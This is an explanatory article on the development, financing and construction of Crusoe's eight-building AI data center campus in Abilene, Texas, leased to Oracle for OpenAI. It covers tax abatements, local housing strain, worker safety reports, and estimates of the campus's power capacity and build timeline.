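# Crusoe's data center campus in Abilene, Texas: development and partners

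## What is the Abilene campus, and who does what there?

The Abilene campus is a group of eight data center buildings in Abilene, Texas, a city of about 126,000 people nearly 200 miles west of Dallas. The buildings have about four million square feet of floor space in total, and the computers inside train and run artificial intelligence models. Crusoe developed the buildings. The company, founded in 2018, began by mining cryptocurrency and later turned to AI data centers. Oracle, the software and cloud computing company, leases the buildings and owns the chips inside them. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, uses the computing power. Abilene is the first site of Stargate, the data center program that OpenAI announced in January 2025 with Oracle, the Japanese investor SoftBank and the Abu Dhabi fund MGX.

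### Power as a measure of size

Developers usually give the size of a data center in units of electric power, because the power supply limits how many chips can run at once. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 MW. Both measure a rate, as gallons per minute do for water. According to Bloomberg News (2025), 1 GW is typically enough for 200,000 homes in Texas. By that estimate, the 1.2 GW usually quoted for the Abilene campus would supply 240,000 homes, nearly two for every resident of the city.

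Published figures mix two measures of power. IT power is what reaches the computing equipment. Site capacity, which is what the 1.2 GW figure measures, is the total planned for the whole site, including cooling, electrical losses and reserve. At the Microsoft campus, the two-building project next door, Crusoe (2026) lists 336 MW of IT power per building, or 672 MW in total, on a 900 MW site. Comparing the IT power of one such project with the site capacity of another would therefore introduce an error of about a third.

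### A site for bitcoin

The campus began as a project of Lancium, an energy technology firm from Houston. In December 2021, Lancium announced it together with the city and Taylor County, where most of Abilene lies. The campus would cover approximately 800 acres, start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. Lancium and its customers planned to spend $2.4 billion over 20 years and create 57 full-time jobs. The first stage would be about 100,000 square feet of electrical equipment and servers. According to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium* (2021), the campus would host bitcoin mining "and other energy-intensive applications". CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that Lancium had already started on a 325 MW bitcoin site in Fort Stockton, also in Texas.

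Lancium looks for sites where West Texas wind and solar farms at times produce more electricity than the transmission lines can carry away. Its software makes the campus a "controllable load resource", a large customer that can cut its consumption when the grid runs short. Bitcoin mining suited this arrangement because a miner can switch off for an hour and lose little more than that hour's income. When Lancium broke ground, EnergyTech reported that bitcoin miners and computing service providers were among the partners joining the project.

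On June 18, 2024, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced that the city and county had approved an amendment to their agreements with Lancium to allow for "expanded development". The announcement contained no figures and no mention of Crusoe. Work had probably already begun, because the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Project Ludicrous Building 1* (2024), an entry in the state's register of building projects, lists June 1, 2024 as the start date for a data hall of about 480,000 square feet at 351 Lancium Way. On July 18, Crusoe (2024) announced that it would build a 200 MW data center for AI as the first phase of an expansion to 1.2 GW. It said each building would be able to run up to 100,000 GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, on a single network.

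Sources disagree about the size of the site. It was approximately 800 acres in the 2021 plan, about 875 in city documents seen by Bloomberg News, and more than 1,000 in EnergyTech's report at the groundbreaking. Other figures include 1,100 and 1,400 acres. Later purchases probably explain part of the difference. The Microsoft campus stands on land that Lancium bought in 2025, according to Baxtel's *Lancium*, a page in a commercial data center directory. That purchase cannot explain EnergyTech's figure, which is older. Crusoe's buildings take up much less land than any of these totals. Lancium leased Crusoe about 90 acres for the first two buildings, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024).

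### From landowner to user

Five parties stand in a chain between the soil and the AI models.

| Party | Role at the Abilene campus |
|---|---|
| Lancium | Owns the land; provides the grid connection, site engineering and power management |
| Crusoe | Designs, builds and operates the eight buildings |
| Joint venture of Crusoe, funds managed by Blue Owl Capital, and Primary Digital Infrastructure | Funds the buildings, at a cost of roughly $15 billion |
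| Oracle | Leases the buildings and owns the chips |
| OpenAI | Uses the computing power |

Lancium uses the name Lancium Clean Campus for its land, grid connection and substations, which lower the voltage of electricity from the transmission lines so that the buildings can use it. In March 2025 the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025) reported that Lancium had finished a 200 MW substation and was building another of 1 GW. It described Crusoe as the "first specialty developer" there, with others to follow. Lancium can therefore bring other developers and tenants to the site, and Crusoe depends on Lancium for land and grid power.

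Oracle originally planned to lease the data center from Crusoe and sublease it to Microsoft, OpenAI's longtime backer, for OpenAI's use. After the Stargate announcement, Data Center Dynamics reported that the contract was believed to have passed to Stargate, removing Microsoft from the arrangement, though the companies had not yet disclosed the exact terms. Crusoe would not comment on whether the six buildings it was then starting were for Stargate. Microsoft returned to Abilene in 2026 as the customer for the campus next door.

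Local officials had been just as discreet, describing the future tenant as late as November 2024 only as a Fortune 100 company. The national announcement then caused some confusion about how much was being built in Abilene. At the White House in January 2025, Oracle's chairman, Larry Ellison, said ten buildings were under construction. Two weeks later Misty Mayo, who heads the Development Corporation of Abilene, spoke of two at a public meeting, according to the minutes in the corporation's *DCOA Board Meeting General Session Packet* (2025).

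### What the city and county gave

The Development Corporation is the city's agency for attracting employers, and it is funded mostly by a share of local sales tax. In 2021 it helped bring more than 800 acres of Lancium's land inside the city limits, so the city could tax whatever was built there. It also arranged tax abatements, in which a local government gives up part of the property tax on a new investment for a number of years. Neither the city nor the county had signed an abatement in over a decade, according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *TEDC 2025 CEDA Application* (2025), its entry for a state economic development award. The parties amended the agreements again in 2025 to cover the larger project and allow other developers, including Crusoe, to be added.

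The tax discount is 85%, but accounts differ on how long it lasts. Bloomberg News, using city documents, reported that it applies for two decades of operation. An interviewee quoted by Construction Owners said that the city and the county had both agreed to 85% over ten years, and Quartz (2026) also reported that the city collects 15% of the tax for the first decade. The shorter term fits the law better, because the agreements fall under Chapter 312 of the Texas Tax Code, which limits an abatement to ten years. However, buildings finished at different times could each have their own ten-year term.

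The Development Corporation added a $2.5 million cash incentive for Lancium. In return, Lancium had promised in 2021 to spend at least $52.35 million building 100,000 square feet. By March 2025, a 998,000-square-foot facility was under construction at a cost of more than $900 million, and the board voted to pay the incentive at once.

City documents from before the 2025 amendments required 57 full-time positions at an average wage of $57,600 a year. Chow (2026) reviewed the newer tax agreements for TIME in *How the AI Boom Sparked a Housing Crisis in One Texas City* and found that the project must now employ more than 400 people at $57,600 each, and invest more than $3 billion, to earn its tax breaks. Quartz still gave 57 as the contractual minimum in July 2026, but that number dates from Lancium's bitcoin plan. The Development Corporation projected 100 permanent jobs for the first two buildings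 and projects 400 for all eight, at 50 or more per building. It expects the companies to invest $47 billion, or about $118 million for each of the 400 jobs.

Even so, a binding minimum of that size is unusual in Texas. In *Texas local governments giving up more than $1 billion to data centers*, a Texas Tribune investigation, Cobler and Keemahill (2026) counted 53 local tax agreements for 34 data centers. The agreements guaranteed 465 jobs in total, and roughly half had no job requirement. If the count includes the Abilene agreements as Chow read them, the Abilene campus accounts for most of those jobs.

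Other job figures are larger but don't measure the same thing. Oracle expects 1,000 long-term jobs, two and a half times the Development Corporation's number. *The Economic and Fiscal Benefits of a Major Data Center Investment* (2025), by the Texas economics consultancy The Perryman Group, gives a figure of 2,350, which includes shop assistants, suppliers and others whose work would result from the campus.

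### What they expect to collect

In December 2021, Mayo forecast that Lancium's original plan would have a "total projected economic impact" of $993.4 million on the area over 20 years. This is the best-known forecast but also the least useful. Economic impact is a far broader measure than tax revenue, and the plan did not involve Crusoe or AI, so the forecast does not describe the two buildings that Crusoe put up first.

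A newer estimate covers the eight buildings. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Project Radiance* (2025), a fact sheet that uses a local code name for the campus, forecasts property tax of $22.6 million a year for the city and $18.0 million a year for the county, both for 20 years. Those sums equal 32% and 25% of the property tax that the two governments budgeted for fiscal year 2025. Crusoe forecasts "up to" the same percentages, and Oracle's representative told TIME "up to a third". All three appear to be giving the same estimate, which seems to have come from the Development Corporation, whose job is to bring companies to Abilene.

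The Perryman Group projected that, after abatements, the city would receive $21.6 million a year in tax revenue and the county $20.2 million. The city figure matches the Development Corporation's but only partly confirms it, because Perryman's totals include tax on homes and shops that would gain value as the local economy grew. The largest amount in the study by far is $166.7 million a year for the Abilene school district. Texas law does not let school districts grant Chapter 312 abatements.

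Quartz reported that Robert Hanna, the city manager, estimated total tax revenue at about $90 million over 20 years. That is $4.5 million a year, a fifth of the Development Corporation's figure. He may have meant a single stage of the project. That would be consistent with the $4 million that Brian Yates, a city council member, mentioned when he defended the tax breaks at a council meeting. But Quartz presents Hanna's figure as the total, and its account doesn't make clear whether he meant one stage or the whole project.

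### The argument in Abilene

Yates was responding to the objection that the city was giving too much away. He said the project would go elsewhere without the abatement: "It's between $4 million or zero." Many cities make this argument, and some economists doubt it. Timothy Bartik told TIME that data centers may bring some fiscal benefits but that the industry vastly overstates them. It is hard to test whether Abilene would have lost the project. Lancium's stated reasons for choosing the city in 2021 were its location, wind and solar power, workforce and room to grow. By early 2025, Lancium had land and a substation there, and two buildings were going up, so the site was unlikely to end up with nothing. Crusoe could still have put the other six buildings somewhere else.

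Housing has caused more anger than taxes. The city was short of about 5,600 homes before construction began, according to Gene Reed, who runs the Abilene Housing Authority, and then thousands of workers arrived from other states. Chow, citing the property site Zillow, put the average rent at $2,395 a month in early 2026, up $1,000 in a year. By August it was almost $2,600, according to *Officials say data centers can boost local economies* (Hunt, McAfee and Walden, 2026), a report for the Austin station KUT. Housing vouchers generally expire after 90 days, and Reed's agency used to place 80% of voucher holders in that time but now places about half. In June, Abilene Christian University said that more than 100 incoming students had nowhere to live. Gene Lantrip, a local homebuilder, told The Texas Tribune that a house takes two months longer to build than it did before the data centers came,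 at a time when homebuilders and data centers are competing for the same electricians.

Officials answer that growth brings strains and that the city is dealing with them. Mayor Weldon Hurt pointed to a 1,000-unit housing project that the city had approved, and Doug Peters of the Chamber of Commerce said that the market was responding to demand. In Oracle's *‘Mid-Sized and Mighty’* (2026), an interview on the company's website, Mayo said that crowded stores and traffic represent "excitement" and "opportunity", which will not help someone with an expiring voucher. Her point about money for public works is stronger. Abilene needs $110 million of street repairs and had $7 million for them in its latest budget, so an extra $22.6 million a year, if it comes, would make a real difference. Michael Prado, who finds homes for people at a local shelter, told KUT that he was not sure the housing shortage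 was the data center's fault.

Lexi Smith, whose family home is across the street from the site, complained to KUT about traffic, damaged roads and worse air and water, and said the house no longer had any value as a residence. The project's website says the initial fill needs 8 million gallons of city water, about what a large office uses in a year, as The Texas Tribune (2026) reported.

Abilene's measurable gain so far is in sales tax. Peters said that the city's receipts in 2025 were 40% above the average of the previous four years. The Development Corporation of Abilene received $14.9 million as its share of the tax in fiscal year 2024 and expected $21.8 million for 2026, according to its *DCOA Board Meeting General Session Packet* (2026). Much of this gain comes from construction workers, who will leave. The Perryman Group projected $27.2 million in extra sales tax for the city over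 the construction period, and $2.5 million a year once the campus is running.

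## Who financed it, and how does the $15 billion joint venture work?

The joint venture of Crusoe, Blue Owl's funds and Primary Digital Infrastructure raised about $15 billion to build the eight buildings, nearly two-thirds of it in bank loans. It raised $3.4 billion in October 2024 for the first two buildings and $11.6 billion in May 2025 for the other six. Neither Oracle nor OpenAI owns the buildings. Blue Owl Capital is a New York asset manager that invests for institutions, insurers and individuals. Primary is a small advisory and investment firm that four data center executives founded in 2024.

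### The forward takeout

On October 15, 2024, Crusoe (2024) announced the joint venture and its first project, a build-to-suit data center of two buildings with 206 MW of IT power. A tenant had already leased all of it long term. Crusoe described the tenant only as a Fortune 100 "hyperscale" company, one that runs computing on a very large scale. Data Center Dynamics pointed to earlier reports that the tenant was Oracle. *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project Leased to Oracle* (Coen, 2025) reports that Bloomberg's sources also named Oracle in January 2025.

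Crusoe called the arrangement a "fully funded forward takeout". In a forward takeout, an investor agrees before a building is finished to fund or buy it on set terms. Few developers can leave billions of dollars in one property for 15 years, so an investor with long-term money takes the developer's place. Bill Stein, Primary's chief investment officer, said the point was to let developers "recycle capital", or get their money back and start the next project.

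At Abilene the steps were roughly these:

1. Crusoe leased land from Lancium and started work in June 2024.
2. By October, Oracle had signed a long-term lease on the two unfinished buildings.
3. The joint venture committed $3.4 billion. Blue Owl's funds and Primary acted as sponsors, the parties that organize a project and put in the owners' money.
4. In January 2025, JPMorgan Chase lent $2.3 billion of that sum for construction.
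5. Once a building is ready, Oracle pays rent. The rent goes first to the lenders, and the owners keep what is left.

The joint venture itself took out the construction loan, according to *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing*, a notice from Blue Owl's lawyers, Kirkland & Ellis. Blue Owl's funds therefore had money at risk during construction. In the simplest kind of forward takeout, by contrast, the developer borrows to build and the investor pays only on completion. It isn't clear who paid for the four months of work before the deal.

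### Borrowing against a lease

An unfinished data center earns nothing and would be hard to sell. Without a tenant, a lender has to guess whether anyone will rent the building and at what price. A signed lease narrows the risks to the developer finishing late or over budget and the tenant not paying. If the tenant has an investment-grade credit rating, meaning that rating agencies think it unlikely to default, banks will lend amounts that Crusoe could never have borrowed on its own credit. Chase Lochmiller, Crusoe's chief executive, made this argument in a May 2025 interview, according to TBPN Digest's *Crusoe Energy secures $15B financing for 1.2 GW Abilene data center campus* (2025). The summary gets his surname wrong, so it is best to rely on it only where other sources agree.

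Bond investors have since priced data center debt according to the tenant's credit. In early 2026, the developer Applied Digital sold bonds for a North Dakota data center with a 15-year lease to an Oracle subsidiary. PFI's *DC deals go short* (2026) reported that the rating agency Fitch had concluded the rent over those 15 years would repay the debt, "eliminating renewal risk". The bonds yielded about 7.2%. (PFI swaps the yield and the coupon. The bonds sold below face value, so the yield must be the higher number.) In September 2026, a Blue Owl affiliate and its partners sold bonds for a Virginia data center leased to CoreWeave, an AI cloud company without an investment-grade rating. Those yielded 9.25%, about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for debt with the same rating, according to 赵's *AI算力融资正被重新定价*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

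Both issues were five-year bonds rated BB–, three steps below investment grade. The six months between the sales may explain some of the difference in yield, but the rating agency S&P named CoreWeave's credit as a key risk. On loans the size of Abilene's, an extra two percentage points of interest would cost almost $190 million a year. Even 15 years of Oracle's rent did not earn the North Dakota bonds an investment-grade rating.

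### What is known of the lease

Crusoe describes the lease only as long-term in its announcements, but the reported 15-year term is well supported. The Financial Times and The Information, a technology news site, both reported it in May 2025, and Siegler quotes the passages in *The Stargate Data Center Layer Cake*. The same number appears in Lochmiller's interview. The buildings opened many months apart, and none of these accounts makes clear whether each has its own 15-year term.

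Crusoe's data center income comes mainly from 15-year "triple-net" leases and from selling power, according to *Crusoe*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra. Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays property tax, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. If the Abilene lease is triple-net, Oracle pays the city and county taxes and benefits from the 85% discount. Oracle probably also pays separately for some of its electricity. Husch Blackwell, Crusoe's local law firm, worked on the rules for selling private power to the tenant.

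Oracle's rent is not public, but the CoreWeave lease allows a rough estimate. That lease is worth $2.94 billion over 15 years for 76 MW, or about $2.6 million per MW each year. At that rate, Oracle would pay $2.1 billion a year for the 824 MW of IT power in all eight buildings. Repaying $9.4 billion of loans over 15 years at 7% interest would take about $1.0 billion a year. Oracle probably pays less per MW than CoreWeave because it is a safer tenant with a much larger order. Even at three-quarters of CoreWeave's rate, the rent would exceed the loan payments by about half. This fits Lochmiller's reported statement that rent exceeds debt payments over the term.

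### What each partner put in

Crusoe's role in the project has changed. In July 2024, it said it would own and develop the data center. In October, it was designing, building and operating the first two buildings, with Blue Owl's funds and Primary as the sponsors. By May 2025, it was presenting itself as a joint sponsor of the six new buildings (Crusoe, 2025). It may have held a share of the first two all along, since it belonged to the joint venture from the start. Lochmiller said Crusoe co-owns the whole campus and earns money from developing the buildings and from rent.

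The partners have not published their shares. The Financial Times reported that Crusoe and Blue Owl had invested about $5 billion in cash, most of which was probably Blue Owl's. According to Sacra, Crusoe had raised about $3.9 billion in total by October 2025, including almost $1.4 billion that month. Even if Crusoe had put everything it raised before that month into Abilene, Blue Owl's funds would have had to supply half of the cash. Data Center Frontier's *Blue Owl Builds a Capital Platform for the Hyperscale AI Era* (2026) describes the role of Blue Owl, which doesn't run the buildings, as providing long-term capital.

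Primary contributed mostly contacts and experience. "Primary essentially put the deal together," its co-founder John Sheputis said in Bisnow's *New Data Center Firm Led By Industry Vets Helps Secure $11.6B Financing*. Crusoe had never built anything near this size and Blue Owl was new to the industry, while Primary's Stein had run Digital Realty, one of the largest data center owners. Bisnow described Primary's own investment in the venture as "comparatively small", and its share appears to be undisclosed. Accounts differ on whether Primary is an owner. The Financial Times named only Crusoe and Blue Owl, while The Information and PFI included Primary. Kirkland & Ellis described the first deal as a joint venture between Blue Owl's funds and Crusoe that Primary "facilitated and advised on".

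The October 2024 announcement identified Stein as both Primary's investment chief and a "current Crusoe advisor". Sheputis told Bisnow that Primary gave Blue Owl a trusted source of due diligence, the checking an investor does before it commits money. The partners disclosed Stein's advisory role publicly, so Blue Owl must have known of it, and go-betweens in property deals often work with both sides. But the role meant that Primary's good opinion of Crusoe was not independent.

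### Adding up the $15 billion

In May 2025, the joint venture announced its second phase and raised another $11.6 billion in debt and equity (the owners' own money). JPMorgan led a group of banks that lent $7.1 billion of it, according to Commercial Observer's *JP Morgan Chase Lends $7B on Oracle-Leased Texas Data Center Development* (2025). The property firm Newmark arranged both construction loans. The Information reported that the second loan left the project fully funded.

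| | First two buildings | Next six buildings | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total funding | $3.4 billion | $11.6 billion | $15.0 billion |
| Construction loan | $2.3 billion | $7.1 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Equity (total minus loan) | $1.1 billion | $4.5 billion | $5.6 billion |
| Loan as share of total | 68% | 61% | 63% |
| IT power | 206 MW | 618 MW | 824 MW |
| Funding per MW of IT power | $16.5 million | $18.8 million | $18.2 million |

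Other published figures don't quite match these. According to a Reuters report in Deccan Chronicle, *Oracle To Buy $40 Billion Of Nvidia Chips For OpenAI's US Data Center*, the Financial Times put the two loans at $9.6 billion. That is $200 million more than the sum of their reported amounts. Adding the Financial Times's figure of $5 billion in cash brings the total to $14.6 billion. Rounding could account for most of these differences. Bisnow's figure of $4 billion for the first phase is harder to explain, unless it includes money that the October announcement left out.

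The Information reported a cost of $1.4 billion per building, or $11.2 billion for eight. The other $3.8 billion of the joint venture's $15 billion may have gone to the on-site power plant, interest during construction, fees and reserves, but nobody has published a breakdown. The $15 billion is best read as the amount the joint venture raised, and the buildings may have cost less.

The six later buildings needed 14% more money per MW than the first two, and the partners have not said why. This comparison holds only if both groups are measured by IT power, at 103 MW per building. Subtracting the first two buildings' 206 MW of IT power from the campus's 1.2 GW of site capacity would leave 994 MW for the later buildings, or $11.7 million per MW, and wrongly suggest that building had become cheaper.

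### The chips cost extra

In *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks large data centers, put the capital cost of the whole data center at $31.2 billion as of November 2026. That is $16.2 billion more than the joint venture raised. The difference is probably the cost of the chips, which Oracle buys itself rather than through the joint venture.

Subtracting the joint venture's $15 billion from Epoch AI's total cost for the campus gives only a rough idea of what the chips cost. Epoch AI does not separate chips from buildings, and it adds the same $3.9 billion for every building, although the later ones needed more funding than the first two. Its total therefore looks like a standard cost per MW multiplied by the campus's IT power.

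The Financial Times reported that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on roughly 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips for Abilene, or about $100,000 per chip. The gap between Epoch AI's estimate and the $15 billion works out to only about $40,000 per chip. Part of the difference may come from how chips are counted, since a GB200 "superchip" contains two GPUs and many sources use the name for just one of them. Oracle's order may also include networking and other equipment that Epoch AI prices differently. Adding the reported $40 billion to the $15 billion gives $55 billion. The Development Corporation of Abilene's forecast of $47 billion in investment is between that sum and Epoch AI's estimate.

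### Lancium's investors, and Nvidia's several roles

Lancium raised its own money for the land, grid connection and substations. In late 2024 the investment firm Blackstone bought a stake for more than $500 million, according to people quoted in Data Center Knowledge's *Blackstone Invests $500M in Lancium AI Buildout* (2024). That money was for five Texas sites, the first being Abilene, and was meant to last until about 2028.

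In October 2025, Lancium closed a $600 million debt package that the Spanish bank Santander arranged. *Lancium Secures $600MM Debt Financing to Advance Clean Campus Development* (Wilson, 2025) reported that Lancium could also use the money for other sites. According to PFI, the package consists of a $350 million loan and a $250 million standby letter of credit, which is a bank's promise to pay someone else if Lancium fails to. Both run until September 2029.

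In August 2026, The Information reported that Nvidia had agreed to invest $2 billion in Lancium for about 20% of the company. Nvidia would invest another $1 billion, raising its stake to up to about 30%, once more of Lancium's sites reach milestones such as grid connections. The deal valued Lancium at around $10 billion including debt. These figures come from three unnamed people. W.Media's *Lancium partners with NVIDIA to roll out AI platform across its portfolio* (2026) covered the companies' own announcement, which described a technical partnership and gave no sum.

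Nvidia has also bought shares in Crusoe, according to Sacra. If the Lancium deal went through as reported, Nvidia owns part of the landowner and part of the developer, and sells chips to the tenant. Both investments and its chip sales would benefit from the campus doing well, but a collapse in demand for AI computing would hurt them all at once.

Crusoe raised $3.9 billion at a $30.9 billion valuation in its latest funding round, reported in September 2026 (Dina, 2026). That was 11 times its valuation in late 2024. These investors bought shares in the whole company, which has many projects besides Abilene.

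### Signs of strain

The eight buildings were financed before lenders became more cautious. In March 2026, Oracle and OpenAI dropped a plan to expand at Abilene after talks over financing and OpenAI's changing needs dragged on, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026). PFI reported that some lenders feared data centers would take up their entire loan book, and that banks were struggling to find buyers for such loans.

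JPMorgan, the main lender at Abilene, was among the banks looking for others to share the risk of their data center loans, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*. The best-known example is a $38 billion package for Oracle-linked sites elsewhere in Texas and in Wisconsin. The Decoder article doesn't mention the Abilene loans.

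In April 2026, Blue Owl limited withdrawals from two of its private credit funds after investors asked to take out about 22% of the shares in one and more than 40% in the other. Data Center Frontier, which described the episode, also noted reports that Blue Owl had declined to back a $10 billion Oracle campus in Michigan. Blue Owl's money for Abilene came from its real estate funds, so the withdrawals did not directly threaten the project. The firm was growing quickly again by the end of June, according to *Once Down, Blue Owl Finds Its Wings Again* (Sisson, 2026).

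As of December 2026, no refinancing of the Abilene loans or sale of a partner's stake seems to have become public. The owners will probably refinance at some point, because construction loans usually run for only a few years. The loan for the Texas and Wisconsin sites could last six years at most. If the Abilene loans are similar, the owners will need to replace them long before the lease ends, at whatever interest rate lenders then require for a building that depends on Oracle.

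### Who loses if someone cannot pay

If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would take the first loss. It would still owe the joint venture rent for the rest of the 15 years, unless the lease has an unreported exit clause, and it would own a huge number of aging chips. Oracle could look for another customer. It found one at Abilene after Elon Musk's xAI, which had planned to use the site, withdrew in 2024, as Siegler recalls. But demand for AI computing was rising fast then, and OpenAI would be most likely to default when demand was falling.

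If Oracle itself could not pay, the joint venture's owners would take the first losses, up to their roughly $5 billion of equity. The clients of Blue Owl's funds would probably lose the most, followed by Crusoe and, on a smaller scale, Primary. The banks would lose money only if the buildings, or a new tenant's rent, were worth less than the remaining debt, which would require a fall in value of more than 37% from the original $15 billion. That would be a large margin for an office block, but few tenants could use eight buildings designed around one generation of AI chips. The public accounts don't show whether Crusoe or Blue Owl guaranteed any of the loans. Lancium would still own the land and substations, but it would have no customer for most of the power.

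## How was the campus built, and how much of it is running?

At least six of the eight buildings were running by September 2026. The last two probably started running in November, although neither Crusoe nor Oracle seems to have confirmed this by early December. Crusoe built the campus in two phases. Crusoe says the first phase met its deadline, while the second has run some months late.

| | Phase one | Phase two |
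|---|---|---|
| Buildings | 2 | 6 |
| Floor area | 980,000 square feet | About 3 million square feet |
| Construction began | June 2024 | March 2025 |
| Promise | Energized in the first half of 2025 | Complete in mid-2026, later by the end of 2026 |
| Outcome | Energized by about June 2025, fully operational by about the end of the year | Four buildings running by September 2026, the last two probably in November |

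In July 2024 Crusoe promised only that phase one would have power in 2025. In March 2025 it narrowed this to the first half of the year and announced phase two, which it expected to complete in mid-2026 (Crusoe, 2025). A year later, a Converge Digest report on the plan for the Microsoft campus gave the end of 2026 as phase two's completion date. Crusoe doesn't seem to have explained the change.

### How the contractors saved time

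The fullest account of the work is *Project Team Pushes Limits on Abilene Data Center Job*, in the construction trade magazine ENR. In March 2024, about 25 architects, engineers and contractors met at Crusoe's San Francisco office and worked out the design and schedule on whiteboards. DPR Construction led the team, Rosendin Electric ran the electrical work, and Southland Brandt ran the mechanical work. Rosendin's superintendent recalled that they were told to "ignore the way that every other data center has been done."

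Much of the saving came from repetition. Each building has four identical data halls of 106,000 square feet, joined by a central utility hall. DPR's engineers had two weeks to produce a structural design good enough to order steel from the mills, and the first fabricated steel reached the site within three months. Each of the first two buildings has outer walls made of 672 factory-made panels, in only four types. Crews put up 15 to 20 panels a day, which works out to 34 to 45 working days per building and fits the reported total of under eight weeks.

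Inside the buildings, the crew that finished hall A moved to hall C, while the crew from hall B moved to hall D. Each hall took about ten months from start to power, but crews worked on several at once. Rosendin also left out many of the spare circuits that data centers usually include but seldom use. When the team had to swap some equipment, 84 office staff from several companies reworked the plans and cut a possible delay of 154 days to 28.

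These accounts come from the contractors themselves, but an outside comparison supports their general claim of speed. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* reports that the first two buildings were built faster than any others the research firm has measured, at 12 months from the start of vertical construction in September 2024.

Crusoe had about 2,000 workers on the site each day in March 2025 and expected nearly 5,000 at the peak. ENR reported 2,785 in late July. Two months later, an Oracle (2025) fact sheet reported more than 6,400. The two counts probably cover different groups, since the increase is so steep. When Crusoe raised the frame of the eighth building to its full height that November, it thanked 7,000 workers, according to w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025).

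### Injuries and complaints

*Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs*, a TIME investigation (Chow, 2026), reports that three workers suffered broken legs at the site in 2025. The cases come from the files of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator. In May, a small excavator pinned a worker who was guiding it, breaking both his thighbones, his pelvis and an ankle. A week later, glass panels weighing 1,400 pounds fell on another worker's leg. The glass subcontractor told OSHA that its employees had been "in a rush to complete the project". In July, a jack slipped and knocked a third worker off a ladder.

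OSHA fined DPR $5,674 over the excavator, then withdrew the citation and the fine in a settlement. A former OSHA adviser told Chow that this was highly unusual because the settlement confirmed there had been a hazard. The subcontractor in the ladder case had its fine cut from $21,000 to $13,000.

Two electricians, speaking anonymously because they had signed non-disclosure agreements, described 60-hour weeks and handwashing stations without water or soap. They said managers called cold drinking water a "luxury" and took away fans in the summer. One worker recalled an ambulance coming every day for a week. The sheriff's records list only 14 emergency calls from the site since December 2024, so that week would account for half of them. But the records may be incomplete, because they don't include an accident in October 2025. A delivery driver is suing DPR over that accident, and DPR denies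 her allegations.

Oracle replied on the day the article appeared with *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). In it, a senior vice president wrote that the site had air-conditioned rest areas and had undergone more than 14,000 safety inspections. He also wrote that Oracle had received no reports of anyone discouraging workers from drinking water, and that there had been no work-related deaths. A worker died on the site in October 2025. DPR said the death had nothing to do with working conditions, while the police told Chow that they were still waiting for the autopsy.

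Oracle's main evidence is an injury rate about 2.5 times lower than the industry benchmark, over nearly 20 million hours of work, but it declined to give Chow the data. Chow cites a 2004 study that estimated official logs miss 33% to 69% of work injuries. The benchmark comes from the same kind of logs, so Oracle's advantage would disappear only if Abilene's employers missed far more injuries than other builders do. Non-disclosure agreements and a long chain of subcontractors make that possible, but nobody has shown that it happened.

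### Did it take less than a year?

Whether Crusoe built the first two buildings in under a year, as it claims, depends on what counts as finished. A building is energized once it has electric power, even if it contains no chips. "Live" usually means that some computers inside are running a customer's workloads. Epoch AI calls a building operational when its full set of chips should be working.

"Delivered" is the most ambiguous of these words, because Oracle is both a tenant and a supplier. On an earnings call in December 2025, Oracle said it pays nothing on its data center leases until the finished buildings "are delivered to us". On the same call, it also described delivering chips to its own customers. Crusoe can therefore deliver a building to Oracle, which starts the rent, well before Oracle delivers it to OpenAI.

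Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30, 2025 that phase one was live. It said that construction had begun in June 2024, that both buildings had power within a year, and that Oracle had started bringing in racks of chips in June 2025. By this account, the one-year claim is true of electric power but can't be true of a working data center, since the first chips arrived as the year was ending. Oracle went further in its fact sheet, saying that OpenAI's work went live less than a year after groundbreaking, which is hard to reconcile with racks that started arriving in June.

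The same fact sheet, dated a week before Crusoe's announcement, listed one building as running and seven as under construction. Epoch AI also thinks that only Building 1 was fully operational then, and that Building 2 followed around December 24. Counting from June 2024, the first building took almost 16 months and the second almost 19, which is still very fast. By March 2026, Oracle had stated that two buildings were "completely operational", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026).

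### Reading a data center from above

Epoch AI's dates come from satellite and drone images combined with documents. According to its *Methodology*, low-resolution images from a public satellite are enough to show when crews clear land and when roofs go on. Sharper commercial images show cooling units, substations and generators. Permits give floor plans and backup generator sizes, and state building filings give expected completion dates. At Abilene, Epoch AI also looked at parked cars. Neat rows of them suggest that a building has a permanent staff, while trucks and machinery suggest that work continues.

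Cooling equipment matters because nearly all the electricity that enters a computer leaves it as heat. Epoch AI compared hundreds of cooling products and worked out how the capacity of a unit depends on features visible from above, such as the number of fans. It then estimates:

- IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ an allowance for heat from other equipment
- Total power = IT power × the ratio of total power to IT power at peak load

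Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. It once estimated an impossible 1.5 GW for a building in Wisconsin because it mistook one type of cooler for another. It needs the model less at Abilene, because Crusoe has disclosed each building's IT power, about 103 MW. The images are more useful there for working out when each building started.

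| Building | Fully operational (Epoch AI's estimate) | Running total of IT power | Main basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | Crusoe's announcement and a satellite image |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | Completion date in a state filing, and images |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | Images, and an Oracle statement from April |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | Oracle's earnings call |
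| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | Comparison with Building 3 |

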